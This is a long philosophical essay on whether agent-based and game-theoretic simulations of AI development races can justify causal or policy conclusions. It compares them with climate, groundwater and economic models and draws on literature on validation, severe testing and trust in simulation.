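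In one of their examples, new techniques spread at different speeds among potters from different religious groups in India and Kenya. Manzo and three colleagues took their behavioural assumptions from a theory of how innovations spread through social contact. They built the potters' actual kinship networks into the model and compared its adoption curves with the recorded ones. The same feature of a network could make adoption fast or slow, depending on how the best-connected potters behaved. The researchers had documented this behaviour in the field, but its link to the speed of adoption was new knowledge because it was not in the data that went into the model.

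The race models fall far short of this. Han and colleagues did not measure whether AI companies copy successful rivals, did not take their values for benefit, cost and speed from any company's accounts, and had no recorded race to compare the output with. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, propose two tests of how data-driven a model is: whether the agents start with values from real data on individuals, and whether the model tracks real time series. The race models fail both. Under the "only when" condition in (1), they do not yet supply causally relevant evidence about AI companies.

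Premise (2) is true, and people who dismiss simulations often overlook it. The assumption about interference is one example. Another comes from instrumental variables, a method for extracting causal effects from data without an experiment. The researcher finds something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. To measure the effect of competition on safety, a researcher might use export controls on advanced chips, which keep some rivals out of the race. But this works only if the controls affect the remaining companies' care solely through competition. The controls could also affect it by drawing governments' attention to AI, and no dataset can rule out every such route.

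Two methods can share untestable assumptions and still differ in how informative they are. Even a flawed study of real companies contains some information about them, unlike a race model with invented parameters. *Agent-Based Models as Etio-Prognostic Explanations* (2021) discusses the models used during the COVID-19 pandemic and concludes that they can explain how illness arises and turns out but "cannot help much with causal inference". Casini and Manzo would presumably answer that this depends on how well the modellers met the conditions.

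The case for variety in (4) is more persuasive. An unobserved third factor might explain a statistical association between competition and carelessness, and evidence of a mechanism that leads from one to the other reduces that worry. But other influences may mask the effect of a real mechanism, and only data on outcomes can reveal that. Moneta and Russo (2014) similarly argue that causal claims in econometrics rest on a plurality of evidence.

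Simulations can also test statistical methods. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had used regressions to argue that health-related traits such as obesity spread through social ties. The alternative explanation was homophily, the tendency of similar people to befriend one another. Zachrison and colleagues built a simulated population, switched each process on or off, and ran the same kind of regression on it. The regression correctly detected social influence whether or not homophily was present, but it failed to detect homophily. Researchers could check a statistical study of AI competition in the same way before trusting it. However, most of the evidence on AI races that a simulation would complement doesn't exist yet.

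### Borrowing numbers from elsewhere

A modeller who lacks data on AI companies may take the missing numbers from other industries. Epidemiologists have argued for years about combining numbers from different sources, because their models often use an infection rate from one study and a drug's effect from another.

In *Agent-Based Models for Causal Inference*, Miguel Hernán (2015) described agent-based models as differing from ordinary data analysis in how much they rely on data and how much on theory. Two years later, in *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference*, Eleanor Murray, Hernán and colleagues tested what happens when a model's inputs come from a different population than the one being studied. The g-formula is a statistical method that uses data from one population to estimate what would happen to that population under different treatments.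 Murray and colleagues invented populations of patients, so they knew the right answers. When every input came from the population being studied, both methods correctly estimated mortality and the treatment's effect. When any input came from a different population, the agent-based model gave biased estimates of mortality, and often of the effect too. The populations had identical causal links and differed only in how common an unmeasured cause of death was.

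The effect of rivals in the nine-round race likewise depends on the mix of risks. Suppose nine out of ten races in an industry carry a risk of 0.4 and the tenth a risk of 0.7, and developers copy success within each kind of race. Introducing rivals makes developers careless at 0.4 but not at 0.7, so it makes them careless in 90% of races. In a second industry with the same rules but the proportions reversed, it makes them careless in 10%. A modeller who applied the first industry's measured effect to the second would be wrong by a factor of nine, even with a perfect understanding of the mechanism. We would need to know which unmeasured conditions a number from pharmaceuticals or aviation depends on before using it in a model of AI companies.

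### Comparing causal structures in simulated and real data

Economists have a more direct proposal. Their agent-based models of whole economies usually earn the label "validated" by reproducing known statistical regularities, such as consumption and inflation rising and falling together. As Henschen points out, this regularity fits a world in which consumption drives inflation, one in which inflation drives consumption, and any number of worlds in which something else drives both. Guerini and Moneta (2016), in *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2017, propose to compare the causal relations themselves. Their procedure has five steps:

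1. Put the simulated and the real time series into comparable form.
2. Test whether the statistical properties of the series stay the same over time, and whether one long series is representative of the process behind it.
3. For each dataset, fit a vector autoregression, a model that predicts every variable from recent values of all of them.
4. Use a search algorithm to work out which variables affect which others.
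5. Calculate what share of the causal relations in the two datasets coincide.

The fourth step is necessary because the autoregression leaves the causes ambiguous. Suppose that the variables at time *t*, collected in a list *Y*ₜ, follow

*Y*ₜ = *BY*ₜ + Γ₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + Γₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + εₜ,

where *B* contains the effects that variables have on one another within the same period, the Γs contain the delayed effects, and εₜ stands for independent shocks. The autoregression recovers only

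*Y*ₜ = *A*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *A*ₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + *u*ₜ,

in which the effects within a period have got mixed into everything else. Many different versions of *B* fit the same *A*s. If competition and carelessness jump in the same quarter, the autoregression can't tell us which moved the other.

Guerini and Moneta use an algorithm called LiNGAM, which finds the direction of an effect from the shape of the shocks' distribution. If *X* affects *Z* linearly, subtracting the part of *Z* that *X* accounts for leaves a remainder that is independent of *X*. If we wrongly treat *Z* as the cause and subtract the part of *X* that *Z* seems to account for, the remainder still depends on *Z* in subtle ways, unless the shocks follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The method works provided that the relations are linear, the shocks are not normal, no variable affects itself through a loop within one period, and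 the data include any common causes.

Guerini and Moneta applied the method to the Keynes + Schumpeter model, a simulated economy of firms that Giovanni Dosi and colleagues developed. They compared six of its aggregate variables, including output, unemployment and inflation, with American data from 1959 to 2014. Between 65% and 80% of the causal relations coincided, depending on the estimation technique, and they guessed that this was a positive result. Henschen is less sure, since at least a fifth of the relations in one dataset have no counterpart in the other. He also questions whether the test fits the way the model is used. Dosi and colleagues found that growth rises when they improve the simulated firms' ability to find innovations, and concluded that policies favouring innovation promote growth. Henschen notes that the test doesn't match this use of the model, because it covered only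 aggregate variables and left out the firms.

### Henschen's three problems

Henschen argues that applying the method to the whole model faces three deeper problems.

The first is expectations. They may drive both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and he doubts that we can measure them. People's statements about what they expect are hard to verify, and they revise their expectations more often than anyone surveys them. This problem is acute in AI races. If executives come to believe that very powerful AI is close, new companies may enter the field and existing ones may cut their testing, so competition and carelessness will rise together even if neither affects the other. Expectations can also keep an actual-cause claim from supporting a policy claim. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people anticipate a policy and adapt to it, which can change the relationship the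 policy relies on.

Another difficulty arises if the economy is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference grows roughly in proportion to e^(λ*t*), where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. With λ = 0.1 per quarter, a difference grows about 55-fold in ten years. A factor that modellers left out because it hardly varied could then have large effects. Henschen doesn't claim that economies are chaotic, but says that we would need extremely long time series to find out whether a system with many variables is.

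The last problem concerns aggregates that affect individuals. Total cholesterol is the sum of a harmful kind and a protective kind, so the effect of a rise on the heart depends on which kind increased. Henschen finds the same problem in claims that national output affects a firm's expectations, because the firm's own output matters more to those expectations than other firms' output does. "Competition" in AI is probably an aggregate of this sort. One rival a month behind may put more pressure on a laboratory than five rivals three years behind, and a policy that reduced the number of rivals could leave the close one in place.

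Henschen thinks the first two problems can be solved in principle, the first with better ways of measuring expectations and the second with longer time series. The third requires knowing how individuals form expectations, so it can't be solved until the first is. He may be too pessimistic about surveys. Charles Manski, an economist who has worked on them for decades, believes their main difficulties can be overcome. AI executives often state their expectations in public, although they may tailor what they say to investors and regulators.

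The first obstacle to applying this procedure to AI races is a shortage of data. Guerini and Moneta had 222 quarters of data. If we date the current race from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, we have about 16. With six variables and two lags, each equation would have 13 coefficients to estimate from 14 usable observations. Monthly data would provide more observations, but nobody publishes a monthly measure of how carefully each company develops its systems. The industry has also changed so quickly that the second step of the procedure would probably fail, and one long series is unlikely to represent a race that ends when somebody wins. The race model isn't ready for the comparison either, because its rounds don't correspond to any number of weeks or months. Takeoff models are better suited to it because they produce dated series for quantities such as computing power, some of which researchers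 do measure.

### Argument or experiment

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a simulation is, and the answer affects how strong a conclusion a simulation can support. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that simulations are arguments whose premises are the assumptions in the program. The computer draws out consequences that people couldn't work out unaided. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, extend this view to simulations that use random numbers. On their account, drawing 10,000 random samples from a takeoff model provides no new empirical evidence, because every result follows from the model's assumptions.

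If they are right, a simulation supports its conclusion only as strongly as we can support all its premises together. The nine-round race assumes, among other things, that developers copy success, that rivals are equal, that the prize is fixed and that the risk is private. Someone who gave each of these assumptions a probability of 0.8, and treated them as independent, would have to put the probability that all four are true at 0.41. If one of them were false, the conclusion could still be true, but the simulation would no longer be a reason to believe it.

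Others have argued that simulations literally are experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the most explicit early version of this view to Norton and Suppe in 2001 (a different Norton). They held that a simulation can detect real phenomena, as an instrument does, when certain formal relations hold between the model, the physical system and the computer. That would allow very strong conclusions, but the encyclopedia objects that real simulations seldom meet these strict conditions. A race model of developers with two or three strategies certainly doesn't meet them.

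Experimenters, like simulators, can work on a stand-in for the object of interest. Medical researchers experiment on mice to learn about people, and they too need an argument that the result carries over. A common objection to calling simulations experiments, that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest while a simulator controls only a model of it, therefore overstates the difference. For the same reason, Parke disputes that experiments as such justify better inferences than simulations. Wendy Parker holds that relevant similarity to the target is what matters, whatever the investigator manipulates. A good simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* takes a middle position and calls simulations surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system.

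On Parker's view, a race model could in principle support a conclusion as strong as an experiment's, but only to the extent that we have evidence that simulated developers resemble real ones in the relevant respects. Parker has also proposed a more demanding test, adapted from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which a result supports a hypothesis only if the simulation would have been unlikely to give that result if the hypothesis were false. Even if competition had no effect on how carefully real AI companies work, the nine-round race would still produce careless developers at every risk below 0.66, because the calculation uses no information about those companies.

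## How simulations of physical systems earn trust, and why social ones differ

People rely on many simulations that nobody has put through Parker's test. Engineers design wings using airflow simulations, and governments use climate simulations for planning. The usual explanation is that physical simulations are credible because they start from laws that physicists have tested for centuries, such as the conservation of momentum. Nobody has found laws like that for companies or societies, so social simulations can't get their credibility this way.

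The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between the two main types of simulation. Equation-based simulations are most common where an established theory supplies equations for the whole system, while agent-based simulations have no such equations.

This contrast is mostly right about social simulations, but it understates how hard it is to establish trust in physical ones. Atmospheric modelling is a good test case because the laws governing the movement of air are among the best established.

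### Six equations and a run that blew up

*Validation of Simulation* (Küppers and Lenhard, 2005) describes how Norman Phillips, a meteorologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, simulated the circulation of the entire atmosphere in 1955 with only six equations from hydrodynamics. The equations describe continuous change at every point in the air, which no computer can handle directly, so Phillips calculated pressure, temperature and wind speed at each point on a grid, one time step after another. The simulated air settled into stable patterns, including the surface westerlies, a belt of winds that blow from the west. Experts had doubted that such a simple model could produce these patterns, but the match with the observed winds persuaded them.

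After about four weeks of simulated time, however, the flow became disordered. Phillips blamed truncation errors, the small errors that come from calculating continuous change in discrete steps.

A weight on a spring shows how the right law can produce a wrong run. Let *x* be the weight's distance from its resting point and *v* its velocity, in units chosen so that *x* changes at the rate *v* and *v* changes at the rate −*x*. Without friction, the energy (*x*² + *v*²)/2 stays constant. The obvious program takes small steps of length *h*:

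new *x* = *x* + *hv*, new *v* = *v* − *hx*.

If we square the two new values and add them, we find that the energy after each step is exactly 1 + *h*² times the energy before it. With *h* = 0.1, the weight's energy grows by 1% per step, or 87% per swing, and after ten swings it is about 500 times too high. This happens even though the law is correct and the program does what its author intended, and smaller steps only slow the growth.

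A better program uses the average of the old and new values:

new *x* = *x* + *h*(*v* + new *v*)/2, new *v* = *v* − *h*(*x* + new *x*)/2.

The energy now stays constant. The timing of the swings is slightly off, so the solution is still not exact, but the simulation can run forever.

The instability in simulations of the atmosphere was more complicated, and for years most researchers tried to smooth the errors away before they could grow. Akio Arakawa, a meteorologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, instead replaced the Jacobian, the part of the equations that describes how the flow carries its own swirls along, with a substitute that kept the total kinetic energy constant. He proved that this stopped the errors from growing out of control. His colleagues were sceptical of a model that conserved kinetic energy, because friction in the real atmosphere turns some of it into heat.

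In a trial that Küppers and Lenhard date to 1978, Jule Charney ran three models of the global circulation from the same starting conditions to see how fast small initial errors would grow. The models from Livermore and Princeton relied on smoothing. Only the third, Arakawa's, showed the irregular, never-repeating behaviour of the real atmosphere outside the tropics, so researchers used his results as their guide to how predictable the weather is.

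Küppers and Lenhard conclude that a simulation's performance matters more than its theoretical accuracy. In their view, a simulation imitates its target's behaviour, and can do so without sharing the target's structure. Modellers therefore can't validate it by pointing to the laws they started from, and have to compare its output with data.

They are right about the comparison, but they overstate the break with theory. Arakawa's 1966 paper treated a frictionless fluid in two dimensions, for which the exact equations conserve kinetic energy. Ordinary grid methods don't conserve it, just as the obvious program didn't for the spring. Arakawa's substitute restored this property of the exact equations, and it approaches the original Jacobian as the grid gets finer. Modellers can add friction as a separate term.

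So the physical laws narrowly limited what Arakawa could change to repair Phillips's run, though they did not guarantee that the run would work. The teams in Charney's trial were trying to calculate the same motion of air but disagreed about how to do it.

This background agreement also affects how climate scientists interpret disagreements between their models. In 2000, researchers compared a Canadian and a British model's predictions for the United States and found that they differed for individual regions, such as on whether the Midwest would have dry or wet summers. As Küppers and Lenhard explain, climate scientists treat such differences as a measure of how uncertain the current models are. They expect the differences to shrink as the models improve, because they assume that the underlying dynamics are stable. The race models of 2020 and 2026 also disagree, but adding detail would not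 obviously make them agree, because they start from different treatments of time.

### Downward, motley and autonomous

Winsberg (1999), in *Sanctioning Models*, argued that philosophers had studied how scientists justify theories but had neglected how they justify applying them. He thought that simulation needed its own account of what justifies belief in the results, and that this account must deal with three features of simulation. First, inference runs downward, from an accepted theory, such as hydrodynamics for the atmosphere, to a particular case. Second, the ingredients are motley, since the result also depends on approximations, programming tricks and fictions. John von Neumann, for example, gave his simulated shock waves an artificial viscosity to make them behave realistically. Third, simulation is autonomous from observation, because people tend to simulate things on which they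 have little data and so cannot rely entirely on comparing the results with observations.

Parker objects that this describes only fields in which theory drives the simulation. The race models support her objection, because they are motley and certainly autonomous but do not start from an accepted theory of how AI developers behave. Evolutionary game theory, which a defender might name as their starting point, shows only what happens if developers copy successful strategies. It does not imply that they do, whereas hydrodynamics does imply something about how air moves.

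Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, object instead that none of the three features is new. Scientists who work with pencil and paper also start from theory without deducing their models from it, leave things out for convenience, and draw conclusions they can't check directly. The features also don't justify anything by themselves. Their example is the real-business-cycle model, which explains booms and recessions as the outcome of rational choices in an economy where supply equals demand. These models start from economic theory, are more than summaries of data, and contain many approximations, yet economists do not generally trust their results, especially when one representative agent stands in for everybody.

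Winsberg replied that the combination of all three features is new. He also told Frigg and Reiss that he had never meant the features as reasons for trusting a simulation, only as facts that an account of trust has to explain. On that reading, the two sides do not disagree much. The economic example is more useful here because it shows that starting from a theory isn't enough unless there is some independent reason to trust the theory.

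Frigg and Reiss do concede that simulation creates one new difficulty. If a model solved on paper fails to match the data, its assumptions are at fault, but if a simulation fails, the fault may lie in either the assumptions or the calculation. Even when a simulation matches the data, an error in the assumptions may have cancelled out an error in the calculation. This difficulty affects the race models less than climate models, because the race models are simple enough to solve exactly.

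Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, argues that simulators can trust their assumptions when they have reliable principles for building models of their target. For someone who simulates fluids, these principles come from the theory of fluids, physical intuition about the case at hand, and computational tricks that have worked before. Winsberg grants that basic theory almost certainly counts for more in physics than elsewhere, and he expects the sources to differ in other fields. But he also holds that experiments come before simulations, since we rely on such principles only after testing them against experiment and observation. At a 1960 conference, the meteorologist George Platzman similarly recommended computers for systems whose workings we understand fairly well and laboratory experiments for those we don't. By this standard, researchers are simulating AI races before the work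 that should support those simulations has been done.

### Open systems

A physical simulation based on good principles is still not proven true. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. To "verify" here means to show that the model is true, not just to check the program. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can interfere. The paper's example of an open system is a writer who says she will stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died, so her statement was incomplete rather than false.

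Groundwater models are open in more technical ways. Modellers need to know how easily water flows through the rock in each grid cell, which may be metres or kilometres across, but they only have measurements from much smaller samples at a limited number of places. Drilling enough holes to measure every cell might change how easily the water flows. So they calibrate the model, which means adjusting the unknown numbers until the output matches the observations.

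Some hydrologists calibrate a model on half of their data and check it against the other half. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually fails this check and that the modellers then adjust it again, so the second half becomes part of the calibration. They call the resulting agreement "forced empirical adequacy". A good match with the past also gives little assurance about the future. They cite a review of five studies that revisited groundwater models years later, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed unexpectedly.

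Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only partially and by degrees, and that models are most useful for challenging accepted ideas. They expect the same limits in economics. Not everyone draws such a strong conclusion. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists consider validation essential and others consider it impossible.

Some of this disagreement is about what "validation" means. If it means proof, no model of the atmosphere or of an AI race can be validated, and the definition is no use for comparing the two fields. If it means fitness for a purpose, validation is possible, but somebody has to decide what standard a model must meet. Oreskes and colleagues raise this objection against engineers who counted a model of a nuclear waste site as adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, since the regulations themselves might be inadequate.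 The same objection would apply to a government that commissioned a race model to support a law it had already drafted.

Partial confirmation is still useful. Atmospheric modellers can collect much more of it than AI race modellers can, because the two fields differ in five ways.

### Where the fields really differ

**The actors have no accepted equations.** Physical models also contain parts without a proper theory. Clouds are smaller than the cells of a climate model's grid, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas whose parameters have no direct physical meaning. But those formulas are used alongside accepted physical equations that govern the rest of the model. A race model has no such equations to constrain its disputed part, which is how developers behave.

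In the three careless industries, for example, the same rise in risk made the copiers careful but did not change the others. No law of corporate behaviour lets us determine which of those industries we are dealing with.

**Parameters that change with the policy.** In 1976, Robert Lucas criticized economists who used estimates of how people had behaved under old policies to predict the effects of new ones, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. High inflation, for example, had often gone together with low unemployment. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers may come to expect higher prices and demand higher wages, and then the extra jobs disappear.

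In Han and colleagues' race model, the speed of unsafe work, *s*, is partly a choice even though it looks like a technical constant, because real companies decide how many tests to skip. In short races, safety spreads when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 when *s* = 1.5. Suppose the risk is 0.7 and a regulator raises it to 0.8, expecting safety to spread. The companies that still want to gamble may decide that the greater risk is only worth taking at a higher speed. If they raise *s* to 2, the threshold becomes 0.83 and the policy fails. A regulator could measure *s* perfectly before the change and still be wrong about the policy's effect. Climate modelers don't have this problem with the viscosity of air, because it doesn't depend on what a government plans to do.

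Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from things they hoped policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Real-business-cycle models came out of this approach, so the distrust of them that Frigg and Reiss report is discouraging. Agent-based modellers can similarly give their agents rules that refer to expectations. This helps only if the rules stay the same when the policy changes, so modellers need to check whether they do.

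Weather and climate models can be tested against past cases, but models of AI races have no comparable record because no race to build very powerful AI has finished. A weather service that issues one forecast a day can compare 3,650 forecasts with the weather in a decade. Climate modellers have only one climate to work with, but it has a long history. One of them told interviewers that he would have complete confidence in the best models if they reproduced the ice ages and rapid changes of the last hundred thousand years. The argument made by Oreskes and colleagues implies that he should be less confident, since future conditions may differ. Race modellers could use older races, such as the ones for nuclear weapons or the Moon, but they would need to argue that those races resemble this one in the respects that matter.

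More cases would not necessarily solve the problem. Economists have had many recessions to learn from, and they still find the next one hard to predict. Küppers and Lenhard quote a mailing-list remark by Scott Moss, who works on social simulation, that nobody has ever correctly forecast a turning point in the economy or the financial markets. That claim is too sweeping to accept without a survey of forecasts.

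Publishing a prediction about an AI race can change the outcome, whereas a forecast does not change a storm's course. AI developers can read about race models, for instance in the 2021 article in The Conversation. In the nine-round race with a risk of 0.6, a developer does best to be careful if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be careful too. Suppose that two developers are each 75% confident, so both are careful. They then read a respected simulation that predicts carelessness, and their confidence falls to 60%. Both become careless, so publishing the prediction has made it come true. Publication could also make the prediction false, if it alarmed a government into regulating the race. At a risk of 0.9, the developers need only 3% confidence, so publishing a prediction would hardly matter. The danger is greatest when each developer's choice depends heavily on what it expects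 of the others, which is also when people most want a forecast.

Climate projections can affect the outcomes they project, because people who read them may cut their emissions. Climate modellers handle this by calculating what would happen under several assumed emissions paths, without predicting which path people will take. They can then model the physical climate without a theory of how readers will respond. Race modellers can't do this, because they are trying to explain how developers respond.

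**Disputed measures of safety and progress.** Oreskes and colleagues note that even the Earth's average temperature depends on many layers of inference. Still, climate scientists broadly agree on what they are trying to measure. In the race models, a developer is either safe or unsafe in each round. But a real company might cut its testing period from ten weeks to five and automate the work, so that it runs three times as many tests as before. It would be less careful if we measure care in weeks, but more careful if we count tests. Someone who predicted that competition would erode safety could claim success, and so could someone who predicted the opposite.

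"Progress" has the same problem. The payoffs in the 2026 game depend on who is ahead when the race ends, but a real company may lead on test scores while trailing in revenue. Companies will prefer whichever measure puts them in front.

### Same problem, different goals?

Küppers and Lenhard argue that validating simulations poses the same problem in the natural and social sciences, and that only the goals differ. Natural scientists usually want the right description of a particular system so that they can predict its behavior. Social scientists often want to find rules that could generate a pattern. Küppers and Lenhard therefore consider it a mistake to treat social simulation as an immature form of physics. They explicitly deny that their argument depends on any fundamental difference between the objects the two fields study.

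The first half of this argument is persuasive. The example of the atmosphere shows that modellers in both fields have to compare output with evidence, even when they have good laws. The point about goals also fits Schelling's model of segregation, which nobody should judge by whether it predicts a real city's population.

But this is only a limited defence of the race models. Han and colleagues promised policies that governments could act on, and the 2021 article included a prediction. Küppers and Lenhard mention other social simulations that aim at prediction, for example to compare tax policies. When a social simulation has the same goal as a climate model, it should meet the same standard, and then it matters that people, unlike air, can choose how they behave and respond to published research. The modellers could legitimately avoid this problem by exploring possible rules instead of making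 predictions, but they would have to give up the policy advice as well.

Küppers and Lenhard also report that the sociologist Klaus Troitzsch suggested asking the people a model represents whether they recognise themselves in it, a test that can apply only to social models. Employees of AI companies could tell a modeller whether their managers imitate more successful rivals. Their answers would be better than no evidence about the copying rule, but their value is limited because a company has reasons to describe itself as careful, and because people often don't know what drives their organisation's decisions.

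### Severe tests

If validation comes in degrees, we need a way to tell strong confirmation from weak. Parker's test is meant to do this by considering how likely the same result would be if the hypothesis were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her complaint that much model evaluation consists of little more than putting the output next to the data. Such a comparison can be a severe test or an empty one, depending on how much freedom the modeller had.

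Suppose historians documented five finished technology races and agreed on whether the developers in each had been careful. In the nine-round race with copying, developers switch from careless to careful when the risk rises above about 0.66. Nobody knows exactly how risky a past race was, so a modeller who looks at the outcomes first can assign a risk of 0.5 to every careless race and 0.8 to every careful one. The model will then fit any of the 32 possible patterns of outcomes. This is another case of forced empirical adequacy, and the fit is no evidence for the model because it was certain in advance.

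Now suppose that someone who doesn't know the outcomes estimates the five risks beforehand. The model then fits only one of the 32 patterns. If each of its predictions were as likely to be wrong as right, it would match all five races about 3% of the time. The same program and history would now provide a fairly severe test, but only of the model's claim about risk, not its claim about competition.

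Parker also wants modellers to list the typical errors in their kind of simulation and check for each one. People who simulate fluids know many of these errors, such as grids that are too coarse and numerical methods that create energy. A list for race models could begin with the wrong behavioural rule, a choice that the modeller has treated as a constant, and a missing actor, such as an investor who rewards speed. It should also cover how the model treats time.

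A model can also be severely tested against future events. Before a new licensing law took effect, a modeller could write down what each behavioural rule implies for the companies the law covers, and name the measure of the companies' care that would decide between the rules. The modeller would have to keep the forecast sealed until the results were in, because companies that read it might change their behaviour.

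## Whether established techniques lend credibility to results

Modellers have no finished AI races to test their simulations against, but they often use established techniques. Astronomers trust simulations of exploding stars partly because the same numerical methods have worked on shock waves in laboratories. If race modellers could likewise point to past successes of their techniques, their results would have some credibility before anyone had gathered data on AI companies.

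### How a technique earns credentials

In *Simulated Experiments*, Winsberg (2003) developed this idea to explain why people trust simulations that contradict the theory they start from. In a real gas, the pressure change across a shock wave occurs within a region far thinner than any cell of a practical grid. Von Neumann and Richtmyer gave their simulated gas an artificial viscosity, which spread the shock over a few cells. Nothing in the theory of fluids justifies this falsehood, so the theory can't be the reason for trusting the result.

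Winsberg's answer comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that experiments "have a life of their own". Hacking meant that laboratory instruments and procedures mature through use, and that people can keep relying on them while theories change. Winsberg thinks the same is true of simulation techniques, including numerical schemes, ways of displaying data and rules of thumb about what to leave out. A technique gains credibility each time its results fit accepted data or pencil-and-paper calculations, or it leads to a successful prediction or a working piece of engineering.

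His main example is the Piecewise Parabolic Method, a descendant of von Neumann's trick. It drops the usual assumption that the flow is smooth, and instead pieces together solutions that contain jumps. Researchers have used it on shock waves in laboratories, supernovae, supersonic jets and discs of gas in space, and it has built up a track record through these uses, much as Arakawa's fix did in meteorology.

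We can set out the argument like this:

1. If a technique has repeatedly given results that fit what we know independently, we have reason to think it reliable for problems of that kind.
2. Technique *T* has such a record.
3. The new simulation uses *T* properly, on a problem of that kind.
4. So we have some reason to believe the new simulation's results, in addition to any support from theory, even if we have few observations of the target.

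Winsberg's version has "when properly used" in place of "of that kind". Some such restriction is necessary, because a method's success with gas bubbles is no reason to trust it with share prices. But the argument then depends mostly on premise (3). The theory of fluids gives us a reason to treat gas in a laboratory and gas in a star as similar problems. Winsberg limits his paper to models that start from well-established theory, where such reasons are available. Race models don't start from such a theory, so a race modeller needs a separate argument that AI companies are like the populations on which the techniques succeeded.

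Winsberg also borrows Hacking's term "self-vindicating" for these techniques, though he prefers to say that they "carry their own credentials". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that both phrases could suggest that a method becomes trustworthy automatically, just by being used. Winsberg means instead that techniques gain credibility by agreeing with things outside the simulation, but the mistake is easy to make in practice. Suppose that fifty papers use the same copying rule and all get plausible results. By the fiftieth, reviewers will have stopped asking about the rule, but if none of the papers compares its results with the conduct of real developers, the fiftieth is no more credible than the first.

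Hacking denied that thought experiments have "a life of their own." A race model with three strategies and invented payoffs is arguably closer to a thought experiment than to the Piecewise Parabolic Method.

### Reliable processes and trusted experts

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, include Winsberg's point in a more general theory. They start from epistemic opacity, the problem that nobody can follow all the steps of a large simulation. If justification required checking every step, no one would be justified in believing the results.

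Durán and Formanek adapt reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own.

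Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting these sources. For example, nobody should trust a run of Schelling's segregation model if the program that scattered the squares "at random" was faulty. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection based on work by John Symons and Jack Horner. A typical scientific program has more than 100 million possible paths through its code, and errors are not scattered randomly among them. Testing a sample of paths therefore doesn't give a dependable estimate of the error rate, which makes it hard to say how reliable the program is.

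This objection hardly affects the race models, because they are small enough for someone to redo the calculation. A more serious difficulty is that a process can be reliable for one kind of conclusion and not for another. The takeover formula has an excellent record of giving true conclusions about populations that follow its rules, but nobody has checked its conclusions about AI companies. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one. Durán (2018), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, leaves out the social sciences, partly because he is not a specialist in them.

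Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms (2014) defend trust in simulations without relying on a success rate. They build on the philosopher Tyler Burge's argument that, other things being equal, we are entitled to rely on our senses and on what others tell us without first collecting evidence that they are reliable. Burge extended this to mathematical proofs that depend on computers, and Barberousse and Vorms extend it further to simulations. They argue that a simulation's output gets its warrant from the experts who built the simulation, the methods they used and the mathematics behind those methods. If they are right, a minister who reads the article in The Conversation may trust its results much as she would trust a colleague's report of a meeting.

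John Symons and Ramón Alvarado (2019) deny that Burge's argument applies to simulations. The argument requires that the computer pass on the warrant of the mathematics without needing other support. In their view, simulations do need other support, because engineering choices and empirical assumptions also affect whether the output is right. They add that we don't trust a person's calculations merely because we trust mathematics. We want evidence that the person is good at it, and we should likewise want evidence about each simulation. Alvarado also points out that complex simulations are often new, or combine familiar parts in new ways, so nobody has tested the whole.

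Symons and Alvarado have the better case here. We can safely trust ordinary testimony partly because errors come to light. If a colleague misreports a meeting, someone else who was there will probably say so, but a wrong conclusion about AI races could go unnoticed for years. And even if Barberousse and Vorms are right about how warrant is transmitted, transmission can't add warrant that was missing at the start. Han and colleagues had no evidence that AI companies copy one another, so they had none to pass on to the minister.

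### A result that depended on the clock

A reputable technique can also produce a result by itself. The best-known example in evolutionary game theory began in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May put the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid to see whether cooperators could survive if everyone interacted only with their neighbours. Defectors take over when every member of a population is equally likely to meet every other.

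Each square of their grid holds a cooperator or a defector, who plays against the eight surrounding squares and, by convention, against itself. Two cooperators get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets *b*, which is greater than 1, and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors get nothing. After each round, every square takes on the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Cooperators survived in clusters, and for some values of *b* a single defector in the middle of the grid grew into patterns like a Persian carpet. The players had no memory and no means of punishment, so the grid seemed enough to sustain cooperation.

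In the original program, all squares updated at the same moment. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that nothing synchronizes when people revise their behavior. When they reran the same computations with squares updating at different times, defection took over whenever the grid started with at least one defector. They concluded that the difference cast doubt on what such simulations imply about cooperation in societies.

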